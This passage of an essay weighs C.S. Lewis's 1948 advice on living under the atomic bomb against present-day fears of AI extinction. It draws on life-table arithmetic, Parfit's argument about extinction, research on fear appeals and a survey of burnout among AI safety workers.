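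One LessWrong user reposted the entire essay, with a note disagreeing with "the supernaturalism towards the end" and recommending the first three paragraphs to people worried about AI. Some commenters were harsher about the rest. One accepted Lewis's point about individual deaths but objected that it matters considerably if we die out thousands or millions of times sooner than we otherwise would. Another did not want religious believers making decisions in an emergency, because they might put off looking for solutions, either trusting God to prevent the worst or thinking that being killed didn't matter. Lewis never says that God will stop the bomb. The concern about indifference to being killed has more basis in the essay, since he says he cannot feel excited about our species ending early.

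For readers worried about AI, the most important omission comes straight after the opening passage, where Lewis turns from a person's own death to the end of civilization. This also leaves out the image of the ship's boiler, a disaster that people might bring on themselves. His advice about what to do can still apply to extinction, because he wrote it for the case in which "we are all going to be destroyed". But anyone who uses the plague to comfort people about extinction is applying Lewis's argument to a case he thought it did not cover.

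## Does the advice encourage complacency? Objections and replies

The complacency objection is that telling people to live normally under a danger they could prevent makes them less likely to prevent it. People often raise it in arguments about AI, but they seldom mention Lewis. His critics can also say that he understates the danger, either because AI adds far more to a person's chance of dying than he thought the bomb did, or because he gives too little weight to what would be lost if everyone died.

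### More than one more chance

Lewis called the bomb "one more chance" of an early death in a world already full of them. The chance added by AI might be larger than all the others combined. People raise this objection in the wider debate about AI risk, not in response to Lewis.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) summarises a post by a LessWrong writer called Justis, who makes a comparison much like Lewis's. He supposes a 2 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and sets it beside an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1 per cent), of an opioid overdose (1.5 per cent) and of cancer (14 per cent). At 2 per cent, AI does look like another entry on Lewis's list, but the timing differs. Cancer mostly kills old people, while a parent who is frightened of AI is usually frightened about the next ten years or so.

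A life table gives a better comparison. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, follow an imaginary 100,000 people through life at the death rates of 2024. Of these, 97,329 reach the age of 35 and 95,262 reach 45, so a 35-year-old has about a 2.1 per cent chance of dying within ten years (2.8 per cent for men and 1.5 per cent for women). Now suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in the same ten years, and that this risk is independent of the ordinary ones. To reach 45 she has to escape both, so her chance of dying first is

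1 − (0.979 × 0.90) ≈ 0.119, or 11.9 per cent.

The same sum gives very different results at other ages.

| Age now | Chance of dying within ten years | With an assumed 10% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14% | 10.1% |
| 35 | 2.1% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 56% | 61% |

Lewis's phrase "one more chance" fairly describes the assumed risk for the eighty-year-old, but for the five-year-old that risk is about seventy times as large as all her other risks of dying before fifteen combined. Lewis was 49 or 50 when he published the essay, and he had fought in one world war and lived through another. The parent of a five-year-old has more reason than he had to find the phrase too mild.

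Lewis's point that death is certain holds whatever chance of an AI catastrophe we assume, but a higher chance means people should expect to die sooner. At 2024 death rates, a 35-year-old can expect to live another 45.6 years. If the catastrophe would come about five years from now, on average, a 10 per cent chance of it reduces her life expectancy by about four years.

She still has an 88 per cent chance of reaching 45, so the ordinary activities on Lewis's list are still worth doing. But she may also decide that a risk nearly five times as large as all her others combined deserves some of her time, and thinking of it as "one more chance" of death could lead her to decide otherwise.

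Some people put the chance of doom much higher than 10 per cent. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Mourning a life without AI*, one commenter put it at about two-thirds and said it could stop them from having a family, if that means raising a child to eighteen. Another put the chance of the family dying in the next twenty years far below 1 per cent. Lewis can't help them settle this disagreement. Scammell and DivineMango suggest that Justis's argument works only if the chance of near-term doom is below about 40 per cent.

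Fear is a poor guide to these numbers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when an outcome is so vivid that people stop considering how likely it is. In one experiment he cites, people would pay only slightly more to avoid a 99 per cent chance of a painful electric shock than a 1 per cent chance. When the penalty was a loss of money, the amount they would pay depended much more on the odds. So Lewis was right to distrust fear, but anyone who takes his advice about it still has to estimate the risk.

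### The years that would be lost

A LessWrong commenter objected to Lewis's own argument, saying that dying out far too soon matters even if all life must end. The user who had posted *On Living in an Atomic Age* there replied "Good point" and edited the introductory note.

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gives the best-known argument for the commenter's view at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

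With a world population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99 per cent would leave 80 million people, and their descendants could rebuild. Killing those 80 million as well would add only 1 per cent to the death toll, but there would be no descendants. Parfit minds this so much because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If civilization is about 5,000 years old and could last that long, only about 1/200,000 of its possible history has passed.

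Parfit compares civilization's past with its possible future and concludes that almost everything is still at stake. Lewis compares civilization's whole span, past and future, with the lifeless time before and after it. Both are right about the proportions, but it's hard to see why the length of a time when nobody is alive should make the inhabited part matter less.

Lewis would probably reply that humanity will die out eventually, so Parfit is only asking to delay the end. He would add that a billion years are worth having only if people can get them by honourable means. Parfit could accept the second point, since preventing a war is usually honourable. But the first would also count against saving one man's life, because forty more years are nothing beside endless time, and Lewis told the students in 1939 that rescuing a drowning man was a duty.

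Lewis could answer that the duty comes from love of one's neighbour, not from adding up years. This is a good answer about people who are already alive, but it is less clear what such love requires for people who will never be born if the species ends. Lewis's belief in another life doesn't help here either, because it offers a future only to people who have existed.

Some philosophers think that nobody is harmed by not being born, and they will see a much smaller difference between Parfit's two wars. They may still find his argument partly persuasive, because he also appeals to what people might yet achieve in science, the arts and morality. Parfit's objection seriously weakens the case for Lewis's calm about extinction. It does much less to weaken his advice about how to spend an evening, unless somebody concludes that people should give up all their free time because a billion years are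 at stake.

### Bicycle wheels in Melbourne

During the pandemic, Earls excused Lewis's advice about the bomb by saying that Lewis's readers were powerless. Matthew Lee Anderson made the same argument in Christianity Today's *On Living in Pandemic Age* (2020), writing that nuclear annihilation "remained in the hands of others". If the advice was good because its readers were powerless, it isn't good for people who can do something about the danger they face.

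Anderson and Earls were only partly right about the bomb. No reader of Lewis could have stopped a missile, but in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, after years of campaigning against fallout. Many of the campaigners were private citizens with no special access to people in power.

A 2026 essay on the EA Forum uses Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) to make the point about AI. In the novel, a cloud of fallout from a nuclear war is drifting south towards Melbourne and will kill everyone there within months. Peter Holmes, a naval officer who has read the reports, spends an afternoon looking for bicycle wheels to build a trailer for the groceries when the petrol runs out. His wife Mary plans a garden.

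The essayist sees the same behaviour in people who ask a chatbot to draft their emails in the morning and read about losing control of AI in the evening. But Peter and Mary had no options left, and "we still have options." Peter and Mary are doing just what Lewis recommends, though the essayist doesn't aim the comparison at him. Nobody could reasonably blame Peter for spending the afternoon looking for the bicycle wheels, but it would have been a serious mistake if he had been one of the few people able to stop the cloud.

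Jeffrey Ladish made a similar complaint in 2022 against Yudkowsky, who had half-jokingly proposed that people worried about AI should aim to die with dignity. The phrase made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but has stopped fighting to survive. He preferred "playing your outs", a term from the card game Magic that means looking for the few moves that could still win and playing as if they will work.

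Scammell and DivineMango put Ladish's advice and Lewis's passage in the same collection. They include the passage because Clara Collier read it at the Bay Area Secular Solstice in December 2022. People were therefore applying it to AI at least half a year before bethhw asked the EA Forum for help. Their copy of the passage leaves out "praying" but keeps "working".

Lewis's best defence against the charge of complacency is that he included "working" among the things people should keep doing. He was criticising dread, not efforts at prevention. For an AI safety researcher or a government official drafting rules for AI companies, carrying on with the job is a way of pursuing the remaining chances of avoiding disaster.

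But Lewis's advice to keep working covers every job. If the danger from AI is real, an engineer building the most powerful systems helps to cause it through her ordinary work, as a weapons physicist did in 1948. The advice gives neither of them a reason to question their work, although Lewis's rule that survival is worth having only by honourable means would give the physicist something to consider.

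### People whose work makes no difference

Most readers aren't causing the danger and can't do much about it. A nurse or bus driver who carries on working doesn't change the risk from AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* for younger LessWrong readers who were worried about the future. He doesn't mention Lewis, but he gives similar advice for a different reason.

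Barak says that if there is a chance X of doom that you cannot control, you should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Companies and societies should worry as long as X is clearly above 0, he says, but individuals should spend most of their time not worrying as long as X is clearly below 1. Barak is telling people how to live in case the disaster doesn't happen, while Lewis was telling them how to live in case it does, but their advice is mostly the same.

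Barak says he does not mean to encourage complacency, and that readers should hold governments and companies, including his own employer, OpenAI, to preparing for the worst. But a society can worry only if some of the people in it do. If every individual leaves the problem to society, nobody will press OpenAI or anyone else to prepare.

One commenter pointed out that people take precautions against much smaller risks. They wear seat belts and avoid smoking, although most people who don't wear seat belts will not die in a crash and most smokers will not die of lung cancer. The commenter thought a risk was worth thinking about unless it was well below 1 per cent. Barak replied that he had recommended taking sensible precautions and then putting the danger out of mind. His advice improves on the opening passage, where Lewis recommends no precautions.

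A driver can protect herself by wearing a seat belt, but nothing she does alone will protect her from an AI that kills everyone. The only precautions that could work are ones people take together, through research, campaigning or law, and any one person's share in them is small. Another EA Forum commenter suggested that Americans outside the field set a reminder to call their senator and representative every month or two, delete Twitter, and otherwise not think about AI risk too much.

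Lewis said something close to this in 1939 about learning life-saving on a dangerous coast. One phone call will probably change nothing, but it takes only ten minutes and leaves plenty of time for the ordinary pleasures Lewis recommends, such as darts. Someone who reads only the 1948 passage would be encouraged to enjoy those pleasures but not to make the call, and for that reader the complacency objection seems right.

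### Does fear make people act?

The complacency objection assumes that calmer people do less. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health, and found that on average such messages moved people modestly in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger, and when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, instead of a repeated one. Work on AI policy takes repeated effort over years, so frightening messages may be less effective at motivating it.

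The evidence on whether climate anxiety leads people to act is mixed. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries. People with more climate anxiety reported greener behaviour in 24 of the countries, but more activism in only 12. They reported worse mental wellbeing in 31. These are correlations. Anxiety may lead people to campaign, but campaigning may also make them anxious, since campaigners read a lot of bad news. Still, the results don't fit Lewis's picture of frightened people as huddled sheep, and they suggest that frightening people into action may do them considerable harm.

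In an interview with Rodriguez (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg said that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but works badly as a permanent state. He asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. She said she would turn it most of the way down but not to zero, a choice Lewis would probably have approved of.

Greenberg also shares Lewis's belief that the situation is less new than people think. Greenberg's grandfather had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world, "and he went and fought against them". This is a better historical example than Lewis's plague and Vikings, because the grandfather kept his head and also acted against the danger. Greenberg illustrates acceptance similarly, with a patient who is probably dying, accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them.

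### The strain on people who try to help

Greenberg's team also surveyed people who work on problems of this kind, and he gave the results in the interview with 80,000 Hours. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The sample included people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement.

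The median respondent ticked six psychological difficulties on the team's list. About 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work, 60 per cent felt like impostors and 59 per cent had some experience of burnout. Fifty-two per cent said the difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

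These figures are rough. Even with a random sample of 80 people, if the survey result was 52 per cent, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 41 to 63 per cent. People who find the work hard also have more reason to fill in a survey about how hard it is, which would push the figures up.

It is also unclear whether the prospect of catastrophe causes the strain. In a comment on the results on the EA Forum, Zsolt Kelly Bene used a chatbot to find comparable figures for young academics and thought they looked much the same. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, for example, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Bene suspected that people in AI safety might prefer a flattering explanation, in which they suffer because their work is so important, to a duller one about long hours and competition for status.

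Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academics have poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if AI safety workers are just as unhappy, something else must be contributing to their unhappiness. Bene answered that many AI safety workers have insecure jobs too. One estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, while organisers of its training programmes expected to offer at least 2,000 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months.

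Bene's argument is the stronger one, but it shows only that the survey can't separate the effects of insecure work from those of fear of catastrophe, which Bene accepts may also contribute. Separating them would require comparing people in AI safety who have permanent jobs with those on short contracts. Lewis's advice about bombs won't do much for people whose trouble is a contract that is about to end.

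The survey does not test Lewis's advice. Greenberg's team did not ask whether respondents had read him, or compare people who keep up their tennis and friendships with people who have given them up. But only 22 per cent reported a fear of death, the main subject of Lewis's opening passage, while 68 per cent could not switch off. For the 68 per cent, the useful part of Lewis may be the pint and the game of darts, because they would have to stop work to enjoy them.
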